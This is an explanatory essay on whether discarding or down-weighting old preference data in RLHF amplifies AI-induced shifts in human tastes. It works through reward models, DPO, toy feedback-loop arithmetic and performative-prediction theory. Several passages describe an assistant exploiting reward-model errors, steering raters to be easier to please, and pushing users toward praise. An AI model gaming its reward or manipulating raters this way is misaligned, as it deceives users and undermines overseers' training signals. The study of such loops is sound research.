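# Whether discarding old preference data amplifies AI-induced shifts in human preferences

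## How preference data are collected, reused and discarded

Preference data are records of people's judgments about which of two or more AI answers is better. Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on these records, because people find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a rule for what makes an answer good. Developers repeatedly collect new judgments, train a new model and release it. The records accumulate over the years while the tastes of the people who supply them keep changing, so in each round developers must decide how much influence older judgments should have on the next model.

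One reason to favor the newest judgments is that the next model has to please people as they are now. But if months of using the assistant have altered what people like, the newest judgments carry that alteration into the next model, which may then alter people's preferences further. Whether discarding older data strengthens this loop depends on how people respond to the assistant and on how preference data are handled, which this section covers first.

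### From one choice to the next model

Suppose someone asks an assistant to comment on a cover letter and sees two answers side by side. Answer A opens with praise and suggests two small edits. Answer B goes straight to three weaknesses. The person picks A. That person is a rater, who may be a paid annotator following written instructions or an ordinary user giving feedback. Lambert reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that professional workforces produce the datasets behind the most popular models. Chat applications also collect choices and thumbs-up or thumbs-down marks from users, sometimes for training and sometimes only to compare models. Many interfaces offer a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but developers commonly reduce the response to a choice between A and B before training.

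In an early and well-documented case from Anthropic, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers hold open-ended conversations with a model and pick the more helpful of two replies at each step. They retrained the model roughly every week and gave crowdworkers the new version. Anyone who did this work for a few months was judging the latest model after long exposure to earlier versions.

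Developers then fit a reward model, which is a model trained on preference data to predict how highly people would rate an answer. It is usually a language model with its last layer changed so that it outputs a single number, the score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

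If A scores 2 and B scores 1, then d is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the difference counts. Fitting infers the scores from raters' choices. If 73 of 100 raters pick A, the two scores should end up about one point apart; if the raters split evenly, the gap should be zero. Each record adds a penalty equal to −log of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. With a one-point gap in A's favor, a rater who picks A adds 0.31 and a rater who picks B adds 1.31, so choices that contradict the current scores have the largest effect on them. Lambert calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature" in *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the book.

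The last step trains the assistant against the reward model. The assistant produces answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the assistant toward the kinds of answers that score well. What the algorithm tries to make large is

average score − β × (distance from the reference model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assistant's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of a reference model, usually the assistant before this stage. The number β sets the size of the penalty for that movement. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the reward model scores answers that no rater has seen, a preference that raters expressed about cover letters can also influence the assistant's comments on business plans.

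Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model, using the assistant's own probabilities in place of the scores. An answer's implied score is β × log(the assistant's probability of producing it ÷ the reference model's probability of producing it), and training feeds the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' scores into the Bradley–Terry formula as before. Raising the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's lowers the penalty. As Lambert points out, standard DPO gives every pair equal weight. A choice from two years ago therefore counts as much as one from yesterday.

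Much preference data now comes from AI models rather than people. According to Lambert, most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods contain a strong AI model's judgments of other models' answers. Changes in human tastes affect such data only indirectly, through whatever human judgments went into training the AI judge.

### Ways to favor recent data

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that developers using RLHF in production keep updating both the preference data and the reward models. Each round produces a new batch of data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes two basic options, which are to fit the reward model to the current round's data alone or to combine data from multiple rounds. The recipe in *RLHF Workflow* (2024) adds each new batch to everything collected so far. Some developers have kept their first comparisons in the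 mixture throughout, as Meta did for Llama 2, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

Recency weighting means giving newer judgments more influence in training. The crudest version is deletion, where the developer trains on the latest batch and drops the rest. A sliding window gives full weight to judgments younger than some cutoff, say nine months, and drops older ones. An exponential discount keeps every judgment but reduces its weight by a fixed proportion for each month of age. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) build this discount into DPO and trace all three approaches to earlier work on learning from a changing environment, where deletion takes the form of periodic restarts.

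With a discount factor of 0.9 per month, a judgment falls to half weight when it is about six and a half months older than the newest one, and to about 0.28 (0.9^12) when it is twelve months older.

| Age of the judgment | All data, equal weight | Latest batch only | Nine-month window | Discount of 0.9 per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 12 months | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |
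| 24 months | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |

Old data matter more collectively than these individual weights suggest. If equal batches have arrived every month for many years, judgments at least a year old still hold about 28 percent of the total weight under the 0.9 discount, compared with none under deletion or the nine-month window.

In the cover-letter example, suppose that raters split evenly between the praising answer and the critical one a year ago, that 73 percent now pick praise, and that the developer has equally many records from each date. A reward model trained only on the new records gives praise a lead of 1.0 point. Training on both sets at equal weight fits the pooled rate of 62 percent and gives a lead of 0.47. With the 0.9 discount, the rate is 68 percent and the lead is 0.75. Earlier data kept in training therefore act as an anchor, holding the model partly to earlier judgments.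 Raters whose preferences have changed will find the anchored model outdated, which is the usual complaint against keeping old data.

The effect of discarding old preference data depends on whether each round of training starts from the original model or continues from the current one. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes both approaches. In what it calls periodic RLHF, each round starts again from the original model and trains on all the batches gathered so far. If a developer deleted the old batches, the next model would retain nothing from them. The paper's online method instead keeps updating one model as choices come in, so old judgments persist in the model's weights even after the records are deleted, although later training may gradually erase them.

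### The age of the answers and the age of the judgment

Developers discard some records because of their quality. Lambert describes a typical vendor contract as weekly batches over about six weeks, with a larger share of the early ones discarded while the two sides settle the instructions. This has little to do with age itself. Two other reasons for discarding data do depend on age, and people easily confuse them.

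One reason to collect fresh data is that the new model's answers no longer resemble the old ones. A reward model fitted to comparisons between clumsy answers may score polished ones inaccurately, and an assistant trained against it can drift toward answers that the reward model overrates. Using answers from the current model keeps the reward model's training data similar to the answers it has to score. Practitioners call such data "on-policy", and Lambert treats the need for it as an important working assumption that is not well documented. But Lambert also notes that the makers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two openly released models, built their preference pairs from the answers of entirely different models.

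The other reason is that the raters have changed. Preference drift is change over time in what raters prefer, whatever its cause. Son and colleagues list new information, a different mix of people answering, and social and cultural trends as causes. All of these could operate without AI assistants, and drift from such causes is independent drift. The AI-induced shift is the part that would not have happened without the AI system. Standard training accounts for neither. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that it treats disagreement among raters as noise around one fixed preference, so if preferences shift, the reward model fits a blend of them. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) had already objected in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that human preferences "constantly drift temporally" while the method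 assumes this does no harm.

The two reasons can look identical from the outside. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a chat system in production, reports that reward models trained on earlier batches predicted the choices in later ones only 50 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Either new kinds of answers or changes in people's tastes could produce that result.

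Every preference record has two ages, the time since a model produced the answers and the time since a rater judged them. These are usually equal because raters see the answers as they come out, but relabeling makes them differ. If a developer shows last year's two cover-letter answers to raters today, the judgment is new but the answers are still a year old. The answers can also be newer than the judgments. Lambert mentions methods in which a reward model labels answers freshly drawn from the assistant during training. If that reward model was fitted to last year's choices, it labels new answers using year-old preferences. A developer worried only about unfamiliar answers could therefore refresh them without adopting the raters' latest tastes.

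A preference judgment can depend on when it was made, even if the models being compared have not changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They kept only pairs of models whose versions never changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of votes for "both are bad" averaged 17.1 percent over the period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share also rose among votes cast by the same person. Choices between the two answers were much steadier, and in 2024 the stronger model's share of them showed no trend.

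The steadier half of that result matters more for RLHF because reward models learn mainly from choices between answers. But it is only partly reassuring, since it measures how often the stronger model won, and a growing taste for praise could help some models and hurt others without changing the overall rate. Voters also wrote their own prompts, so they were judging new answers from old models, which is not quite the same as relabeling old ones.

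Relabeling is hard to interpret because people contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of identical answers after three days, too short a time for their values to have changed much, and preferred the same answer only 68 percent of the time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, which chance could explain, but individual scores moved so much that only a change of about 4.4 points could confidently count as real. So if a third of year-old judgments flip on relabeling, most of the flips may be ordinary inconsistency. A developer would need to repeat the comparisons after a short interval to measure that inconsistency before attributing any additional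 flips to drift.

Existing preference datasets seldom contain enough information to show whether and why raters' preferences changed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk find that the datasets open to analysis contain the prompt, the two answers and the choice, often with a date but without reliable rater identities, and usually with no record of what the rater had seen before. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also reports that widely used datasets lack the repeated items or timing information needed to measure stability. Without a record of what raters had seen before, dated choices can show that preferences changed but not whether an assistant changed them.

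### The argument in four claims

Recency weighting follows both independent drift and AI-induced shifts in preferences because it depends only on the date of the data, which raises the worry of a feedback loop. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which a model's outputs change what users find desirable and users' choices among those outputs then supply the next training data. Applying this argument to assistants and old preference data requires four separate claims.

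1. *Using an assistant changes what raters prefer.* People who once split evenly over the two cover-letter answers come to favor praise after months of gentle feedback. The best evidence would come from experiments that assign some people to use an AI system and others to do without, since a comparison group shows what drift would have happened anyway.

2. *The change shows up in new judgments.* Someone's opinions or writing habits could shift while their choices between two answers stay the same. Experiments on people bear on this claim only if they measure such choices. Repeated judgments of unchanged answers or models, as on Chatbot Arena, bear on it too, though they cannot identify the cause.

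3. *Recency weighting passes the change on in full.* In the worked example this held for deletion, which gave praise its whole one-point lead, and only partly for the discount. Training experiments can test the claim on real models by fitting them to the same drifting data with and without the older records. Developers' published practice shows how much old data they drop in the first place.

4. *The next model pushes further in the same direction.* This does not follow from the other three. A model that has caught up with its raters' new taste for praise might simply leave them there. Mathematical models can show when successive shifts shrink and when they grow, but only observation of deployed assistants over several generations could show which of the two happens.

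## A simple model of the feedback loop, with numbers

The last of the four claims, that the next AI model pushes people further in the same direction, is the hardest to judge by intuition. One line of arithmetic can show when such a loop grows. The model below is only an illustration, with numbers that were chosen to make the arithmetic easy and that nobody has measured. Published models, such as the one by Wei, Xie and colleagues, are far more detailed.

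Let h be the raters' average preference, starting at 0. In the cover-letter example, h could be the lead that raters give to the praising answer, in score points. Then h = 0 means an even split, and h = 1 means that 73 percent pick praise. The assistant's own leaning toward praise sits on the same scale. Each round of training and use then follows two rules:

assistant = (1 − k)h + b

new h = h + β × (assistant − h) + v

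The number k is the weight on the original data, which date from before anyone had used the assistant. At k = 0 the developer has discarded them, and a larger k means a stronger anchor. The number b is the overshoot, the lasting gap between how the assistant behaves and what its raters currently want when no old data hold it back. Imperfect training is one possible source. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, some exploitation of the reward model's errors remained after four rounds, even though the simulated rater's tastes never changed. The fraction β is how far people move toward the assistant in each round (it has nothing to do with the penalty β in RLHF), and v is independent drift. Putting the first line into the second gives

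new h = h + βb + v − βk × h

Overshoot and independent drift push h up by a fixed amount each round. The anchor pulls h back, more strongly the further h has moved.

### Five runs

β is 0.2 throughout. If there is no overshoot, no independent drift and no old data, the assistant copies its raters exactly and h stays at 0. Discarding old data therefore doesn't shift preferences by itself, because an assistant that exactly matches people's current preferences has no effect on them.

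With an overshoot of 0.1 and still no old data, the assistant is 0.1 ahead of its raters, who move a fifth of the way toward it, or 0.02. The next assistant learns from their new position and is 0.1 ahead again. After 50 rounds, h has reached 1.0, so an even split has become 73 percent in favor of praise. A developer who compares the assistant with current tastes finds the same 0.1 error in every round and can't tell from that check that tastes have moved.

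With the original data kept at a weight of k = 0.25, the first step is again 0.02, but later steps shrink. At h = 0.2 the assistant is at 0.25, so people move only 0.01. At h = 0.4 the assistant is also at 0.4, so people stop moving. This ceiling equals b/k, or 0.1/0.25. Doubling k would halve the ceiling, while β affects only how fast h approaches it. After 50 rounds h is 0.4 × (1 − 0.95^50), or about 0.37.

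A developer might instead keep every round's data at equal weight, so that the assistant follows the plain average of all past values of h, plus 0.1. This does better at first, with h at about 0.29 after 50 rounds. But the original data's share of the pool falls from half in the second round to 2 percent in the fiftieth, so their influence weakens and h never stops rising. It grows roughly as b × ln(t), where t is the number of rounds, so each tenfold increase in t adds about 0.23. It passes 0.40 after about 150 rounds and would take more than 60,000 to reach 1.0.

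In the last run, there is no overshoot, the anchor is back at 0.25, and tastes drift by v = 0.02 a round for reasons unrelated to the assistant. Because v equals the earlier value of βb, h follows the same path as before to the same ceiling of 0.40. The anchor therefore limits independent change as much as induced change.

| Overshoot b | Independent drift v | Old data in training | h after 50 rounds | Long run |
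|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | 0 | Stays at 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | None | 1.00 | Rises by 0.02 a round |
| 0.1 | 0 | Original data, weight 0.25 | 0.37 | Levels off at 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0 | Every round, equal weight | 0.29 | Rises ever more slowly, without a ceiling |
| 0 | 0.02 | Original data, weight 0.25 | 0.37 | Levels off at 0.40 |

Raters' preferences level off at 0.40 in two of the runs, but the assistants differ. With overshoot, the assistant also ends up at 0.40. With independent drift, it ends up at 0.30, and people keep wanting more than it gives them. Without any assistant, independent drift would have taken h to 1.0 after 50 rounds. The shortfall of 0.63 is therefore also an AI-induced shift, caused by the anchor. An assistant with neither anchor nor overshoot would have followed people's preferences all the way without changing them.

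Sliding windows and discounts give results between those of these runs. Suppose each round lasts a month and the overshoot b is 0.1. If the training data lag behind current tastes by an average of L months, h eventually rises by βb/(1 + βL) a month. A nine-month window has an average lag of four months and slows the rise from 0.020 to 0.011. A discount of 0.9 per month has an average lag of nine months and slows it to 0.007. Neither creates a ceiling, because the data they keep follow the raters' tastes after a delay. A ceiling requires data from a fixed date to keep some weight in training permanently.

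### Three meanings of "amplify"

The claim that discarding old data amplifies a shift could mean that it passes the shift on, lets shifts accumulate, or makes them compound.

An assistant can pass on an earlier shift without overshooting. Suppose an earlier episode moved the raters to h = 0.3, and b and v are now both zero. Without old data, the next assistant is also at 0.3, and people stay there. With an anchor of 0.25, the assistant is at 0.225, and people move back towards zero, reaching 0.285 after one round and about 0.02 after 50. Discarding the old data preserves a shift that the anchor would have undone, but doesn't make it larger, so "amplify" is a strong word for this effect.

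The shift accumulates only if the overshoot is constant. Each round then adds the same 0.02, so the total grows steadily. Old data matter a great deal in this case, because discarding them removes the anchor that would cap the total at 0.40 and lets it rise without limit.

People who speak of a runaway loop usually mean compounding, which requires an overshoot that grows with the shift, b = c × h. An assistant might exaggerate a strong taste for praise more than a weak one, for example. Each round then multiplies h by 1 + β(c − k), so the shift shrinks only if the anchor, k, exceeds c. If c is 0.1 and the developer has discarded the old data (k = 0), the factor is 1.02 and the shift doubles every 35 rounds, so an initial shift of 0.1 becomes 0.27 after 50. With an anchor of 0.05, it still grows, but only to 0.16. With an anchor of 0.25, it falls to 0.02.

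Compounding also looks harmless at first, because the first step from h = 0.1 is only 0.002, a tenth of the step in the accumulating run. Measuring preferences once before and once after a release would not be enough to distinguish compounding from accumulation, which requires checking whether the steps grow over several generations of the assistant.

### Stable points and best points

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a theory of loops like this one, in which a model changes the data on which developers later retrain it. In one of its examples, a bank predicts that a borrower has a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

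A model is called performatively stable if no other model better fits the data that arise after people respond to it. It is called performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data it would itself bring about. Repeated retraining on the latest data can settle only on a stable model, where retraining returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. To put numbers to it, suppose the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time when the model predicts 50 percent, and each additional percentage point in the prediction adds 0.3 points to the true chance. A developer who starts at 50 and keeps retraining will predict 60, then 63, then 63.9, and settle at a stable point of 64.3, where the prediction equals the true chance. But a prediction of 75 percent has a lower average squared error, 0.225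 against 0.230, even though the coin then lands heads only 67.5 percent of the time. The error is lower because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) uses the term "steering" for lowering a model's error by changing people so that they are easier to fit, rather than by learning to fit them as they are. "Optimal" therefore means best for whoever deploys the model. An assistant could score very well by that standard by making its raters easier to please, so retraining that misses the optimum is not necessarily bad for users.

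Retraining misses it because it compares all candidate models on data that the current model brought about, which contain nothing about how people would respond to a different model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can confirm that a model is stable from that model's data alone, but can confirm that it is optimal only by comparing it with every other model, each on its own data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

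Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal points lie close together when people respond only weakly and the error function is well behaved. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that in other conditions the stable point can be the worst one available. In their example, a model has a single setting θ between −1 and 1, people respond with a data point z = 0.75θ, and the error score, where lower is better, is θ²/2 − θz. For any given z the best setting is z itself, so every retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. Starting from θ = 1, the score is −0.25. Moving to 0.75 improves it to −0.28 on the existing data, but once people respond to the new model it is −0.14. In every later round, the developer again sees an improvement on the existing data, but the score gets worse once people respond, and θ approaches 0, the worst possible setting.

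In the one-line model, h stays at its current value if there is no overshoot, independent drift or anchor. If some accident moved raters to 0.3, they would look just as well served as if they had stayed at 0, so their current choices would give the developer no reason to reverse the shift.

Perdomo and colleagues assumed that people respond to each model as though it were the first. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, added memory, so that people respond from wherever earlier models left them. In one of their cases, the population moves a fixed fraction of the way toward its new response in each round, which has the same form as the rule for h. In another, each retrained prediction equals 1 plus 2ε times the previous one, where ε measures how strongly people respond. At ε = 0.4 the predictions settle at 5. At 0.5 they rise by 1 in every round,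 and at 0.6 each rise is 1.2 times the one before. In the theory without memory, the predictions would settle for any ε below 1 with this error function.

### What older data change in the theory

Retraining on old data as well as new can stabilize a feedback loop. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) discusses a case in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise. Retraining on only the latest outcome makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Retraining on the entire history averages the outcomes, and the predictions approach one half. The paper's general result holds however people respond to the predictions. If a developer retrains on all past data with a suitable error function, then picks at random among the models this produces, the mixture is stable on average, meaning that no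 single alternative would have done noticeably better on the data the mixture produced.

This resembles the run that kept every round at equal weight, where h still rose slowly. The two are compatible because the theorem concerns whether the developer has a reason to switch models, not where people end up, and it assumes training that fits its data without a built-in overshoot. The theorem also doesn't fully carry over to reinforcement learning. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) studies systems whose behavior changes both the rewards and how one situation leads to the next. In that setting, mixtures can always reach local stability, meaning that no small adjustment would help, but in some environments every mixture remains clearly worse than some quite different alternative. Assistants that hold long conversations or carry out long tasks may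 be closer to that setting than to single predictions.

Older data can also speed up convergence. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows that averaging data from the two most recent rounds guarantees convergence up to 1.155 on a scale of feedback strength, compared with 1 when using only the latest round. The set of stable points stays the same. This fits the effect of windows and discounts on h. Recent batches change the loop's path and speed, but they all shift with the raters who produce them. Only the fixed anchor, which does not shift with the raters, changed where the loop ended up.

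### Which signals retraining favors

Much of this theory guarantees convergence only when a model has limited influence on people. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens when the influence is strong, and the answer is more reassuring than one might expect. Suppose that an outcome has two parts, a stable signal that does not depend on the model (the quality of a video, say) and an echo of the model's own prediction. Retraining then follows the rule

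new score = s + f × old score

where s is the stable part and f the strength of the feedback. If f is below 1, the score settles at s/(1 − f), wherever it started. Hardt's example is a click that depends 90 percent on how prominently a platform displays an item and 10 percent on the item's quality. Take two items whose true quality differs by one point, and a model that begins with the order reversed, at −1. With f = 0.9 the gap between their scores after t retrainings is 1 − 2 × 0.9^t. It becomes positive at the seventh retraining and then approaches 1. The quality signal wins because it enters afresh every round, while the initial mistake survives only as an ever fainter echo.

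The rule for h has the same form, with f = 1 − βk. Discarding the original data makes f equal to 1, where Hardt finds no stable point as long as any push continues. Hardt's remedy is a penalty that pulls every score toward zero at each retraining, much as an anchor does when the original preference is zero. With a large enough penalty, or with scores rescaled after each round, even very strong feedback leads to the right ranking, though not to the right absolute scores.

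How reassuring this is depends on whether raters have stable tastes to return to. In the one-line model they don't, so each round starts from wherever the last one left them. Suppose instead that people's underlying tastes pull them back toward 0 by 5 percent of the distance each round. With an overshoot of 0.1 and no old data, h would level off at 0.02/0.05, which is again 0.40. Lasting tastes would then limit the shift as much as the 0.25 anchor does. But if using an assistant replaces people's old tastes altogether, only old data can limit the shift.

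People may also be easier to sway on some qualities than on others. Hardt's analysis allows the feedback to vary by quality, so each signal is amplified by a different amount at the stable point. Suppose accuracy has a stable appeal of 0.15 and praise has one of 0.10, but feedback is 0.5 for accuracy and 0.9 for praise. Accuracy settles at 0.15/(1 − 0.5) = 0.30, and praise at 0.10/(1 − 0.9) = 1.0. Retraining has put praise far ahead, although people's own tastes favor accuracy. A penalty of 1, which adds 1 to each denominator, lowers accuracy to 0.10 and praise to about 0.09, putting accuracy ahead again.

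Keeping all the data has a drawback in this theory too. Hardt also considers language models that developers retrain on a mixture of real text and text from earlier models. If a tenth of the data in every round is fresh real text and the rest comes from the latest model, the remaining error falls to a tenth about every 22 rounds. If the developer instead adds the same mixture to a pool that retains all earlier data, even a hundredfold increase in the number of rounds removes only about 37 percent of the remaining error. Each new batch is a smaller share of the pool than the last, so equal weighting slows the correction of an early mistake, just as it slowed the drift in h.

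## Mathematical studies of people and AI systems that change each other

In the one-line model, an anchor limited the AI-induced shift if the assistant overshot, and caused one if tastes were drifting for other reasons. Researchers using fuller models disagree along similar lines. Wei and colleagues find that a model trained only on the outputs its users pick collapses onto a single kind of output, and that data from outside the loop prevent this collapse. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, find that assistants tied to their users' past values hold those users back. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, show how a group can lock in a false belief even when every member keeps a full record of their own evidence.

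### Retraining on the outputs that users pick

Wei and colleagues model a developer who shows users a model's outputs, keeps the ones they pick and trains the next model to produce more like them. Training may also include reference data, a fixed collection of examples from outside the loop. Suppose the outputs come in ten kinds, such as images of airplanes, cats and ships. If η is the share of picked outputs in the training data and 1 − η is the share of reference data, then for each kind

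new share = (1 − η) × reference share + η × old share × H

H measures how much more often users pick that kind than the model produces it. If users choose from a very large set of outputs,

H = e^(τ × score) / (average of e^(τ × score) over the model's outputs)

A kind's score is how well it matches users' current preferences, and τ is how strongly users favor higher-scoring kinds. At τ = 0 they choose at random. With only two outputs to choose from, the choice follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with d multiplied by τ.

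The users change as well:

new preferences = (1 − β) × old preferences + β × average output of the new model

As in the one-line model, β is the fraction of the distance that people move toward the AI system each round. Here, the average output is the mix of kinds, so people who see mostly airplanes gradually come to want mostly airplanes.

Picking has a strong effect in these equations. Suppose there are ten kinds at 10 percent each and users want only airplanes, so airplanes score 1 and everything else scores 0. At τ = 5, e^5 is about 148 and the average is 15.7, which makes H about 9.4 for airplanes. Without reference data, the airplanes' share rises from 10 to 94 percent in one round.

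When η = 1, the system can settle in any state where the model produces only one kind of output and users want only that kind. Wei and colleagues describe their result as lock-in of whatever has an initial advantage, but their theorem shows only that near-total dominance sustains itself. For ten fully distinct kinds, it requires the leader to start with more than 87.5 percent of the model's output and users to want little else. If users choose between only two outputs at τ = 5, the leader needs more than 99.99 percent. The evidence that a small lead grows into dominance is less formal. Picking always favors the higher-scoring kind, and the simulations are consistent with this.

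With reference data, the system has only one resting point and reaches it from any start if η × (Lp + 2Lw) is below 1. Lp and Lw are upper limits on how strongly one round of retraining responds to changes in the model's outputs and in users' preferences, respectively. Under this condition, the resting point depends on the reference data and η but not on the initial preferences.

To illustrate both results, Wei and colleagues retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes. In each round the model generated 10,000 images, and a formula selected 5,000 of them according to the preferences of simulated users, with no human users involved. The researchers then trained the model further on the selected images, mixed with reference images in some runs. With no reference images and users who initially wanted only airplanes, the airplane share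 rose from about 10 percent to over 95 percent in 20 rounds. When the users initially wanted cats, the output shifted toward cats. When reference images spread evenly over the classes made up 90 percent of the mixture, the output stayed close to even whether users initially wanted airplanes or cats. A small language model trained on news articles behaved similarly without reference data, with sports passing 90 percent of its output by the tenth round.

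### How far the image experiment supports the theory

The stable runs used an η of 0.1, about a billion times what the guarantee allows. At the experiment's τ of 5, Lp is about 9.7 × 10⁸ and Lw about 4.9 × 10⁹, so η would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁰, or one picked output in ten billion training examples. Wei and colleagues call the permitted range conservative because both limits describe worst cases. But even for users who pick almost at random, the formula requires η to be below one sixth.

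Solving the equations directly gives a more useful figure. With ten distinct kinds, an even reference mix, exact training and τ = 5, the even mix is the only resting point until η reaches about 0.43. Above that, lopsided resting points appear. At η = 0.5, a population that starts out wanting airplanes can settle at about half airplanes, and one that starts out wanting cats at about half cats. So in this example, the reference data need to make up somewhat more than half of the training mixture to remove the influence of the starting point, though a smaller share still reduces the collapse.

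*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same loop with fixed preferences, gives another practical limit. When users pick one output from two, their choice can at most double the share of any kind of output. So if the model starts at the reference mix and η is below one half, no kind exceeds (1 − η)/(1 − 2η) times its reference share. At η = 0.1 that factor is 1.125, so a kind that makes up 10 percent of the reference data can never pass 11.25 percent. The argument doesn't depend on what users want, so it also covers changing preferences. The limit is useless when users choose from very large sets, as in the airplane experiment.

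The larger problem is that changing preferences played almost no part in that experiment. Wei and colleagues set β at 0.01, so after 20 rounds the original preferences still carried 82 percent of the weight (0.99^20). The simulated users also started with the strongest possible preference for airplanes, so exposure to the model could only weaken it. The calculation in which airplanes reached 94 percent in one round kept preferences fixed.

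Ferbach and colleagues ran an experiment close to the missing control, using the same image collection, choice rule and sharpness of 5, but with fixed preferences. Airplanes dominated within ten rounds. The speeds of collapse aren't comparable, because Ferbach and colleagues kept only one generated image in 20, while Wei and colleagues kept one in two. Wei and colleagues' additional runs also indicate that changing preferences did not drive the collapse. Raising β to 0.3 slowed it, because the users first moved toward the varied images that the model was still producing.

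The collapse with fixed preferences happens because each round of picking raises the typical score as long as scores differ, so the process stops only when all remaining outputs score equally well. Ferbach and colleagues also show that, with very large choice sets, t rounds of picking are equivalent to a single run of RLHF with a penalty of 1/t for departing from the original model. Ten rounds therefore have the same effect as cutting that penalty from 1 to 0.1. The experiments are good evidence that repeated selection can narrow a model's output, but they provide little evidence about whether a change in the users makes this worse.

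Reference data also differ from old preference data. Preference records affect the next assistant through the scores, whereas reference images enter the training mixture directly and fix part of the output. The images don't need to reflect anyone's past tastes either, and a developer can choose them to steer the system toward an outcome the developer has decided on. In one test, Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8 percent of the output. Their algorithm chose reference data with about 24 percent of each and almost nothing else. All four stayed above the target when these data made up only a third of the mixture, whereas all four ended up below it when reference data spread evenly across categories made up half.

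That decision has a drawback that the model leaves out. In the stable runs, users who wanted airplanes received a mixture in which only about one image in ten showed an airplane. Under the second equation, their preferences would slowly move toward that mixture, covering half the distance in about 69 rounds. The reference data would then shape the users' tastes as well as the model's output.

### Assistants that learn slowly about their users

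Tomašev and colleagues give every person a personal assistant that keeps its own estimate of what the person values. Let V be the person's values, M the assistant's estimate of them, and E the values that would serve the person best under current social conditions. Leaving out social influence and random variation, each step changes V and M as follows:

change in V = α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

change in M = λ × (V − M)

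The person moves toward the assistant's estimate at rate α and toward E at rate w, which represents learning from experience. The assistant updates its estimate at rate λ. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but note that this isn't the term's usual meaning. In the equations, α acts as the assistant's influence on the person. E changes over time for reasons such as new technology or an aging population, so it is a source of independent drift.

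The learning rate λ determines how heavily the assistant weights recent information. M is an average of the person's past values in which each value's weight is multiplied by 1 − λ at every step, so at λ = 1 the assistant uses only the latest information.

Suppose that E moves at a constant speed v. Eventually V and M move at the same speed, each some distance behind. For M to keep up, λ × (V − M) must equal v, so the assistant trails the person by v/λ. Its pull on the person is then −αv/λ, which learning has to overcome on top of keeping pace with E. The person therefore trails E by

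lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)

With the simulations' default values of α = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the results are as follows.

| Learning rate λ | Equivalent treatment of old data | Person's lag behind E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Discount of 0.99 per step | 220v |
| 0.1 | Discount of 0.9 per step | 40v |
| 1 | Latest information only | 22v |
| No assistant | None | 20v |

In this model, old data cause the lock-in because an assistant that is slow to update keeps pulling people back toward what they used to value. Discarding the old data removes nearly all of the extra lag.

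The simulations add sudden changes in E for a population of 1,000 people with assistants. Tomašev and colleagues measured how long average well-being, which depends on closeness to E, took to return to 90 percent of its earlier level. Recovery times rose sharply where α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. After an especially large change, a population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α = 0.5 was still far from E when the run ended. That population also kept using its assistants heavily, because use depends on how closely M matches V, and both were out of date together. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

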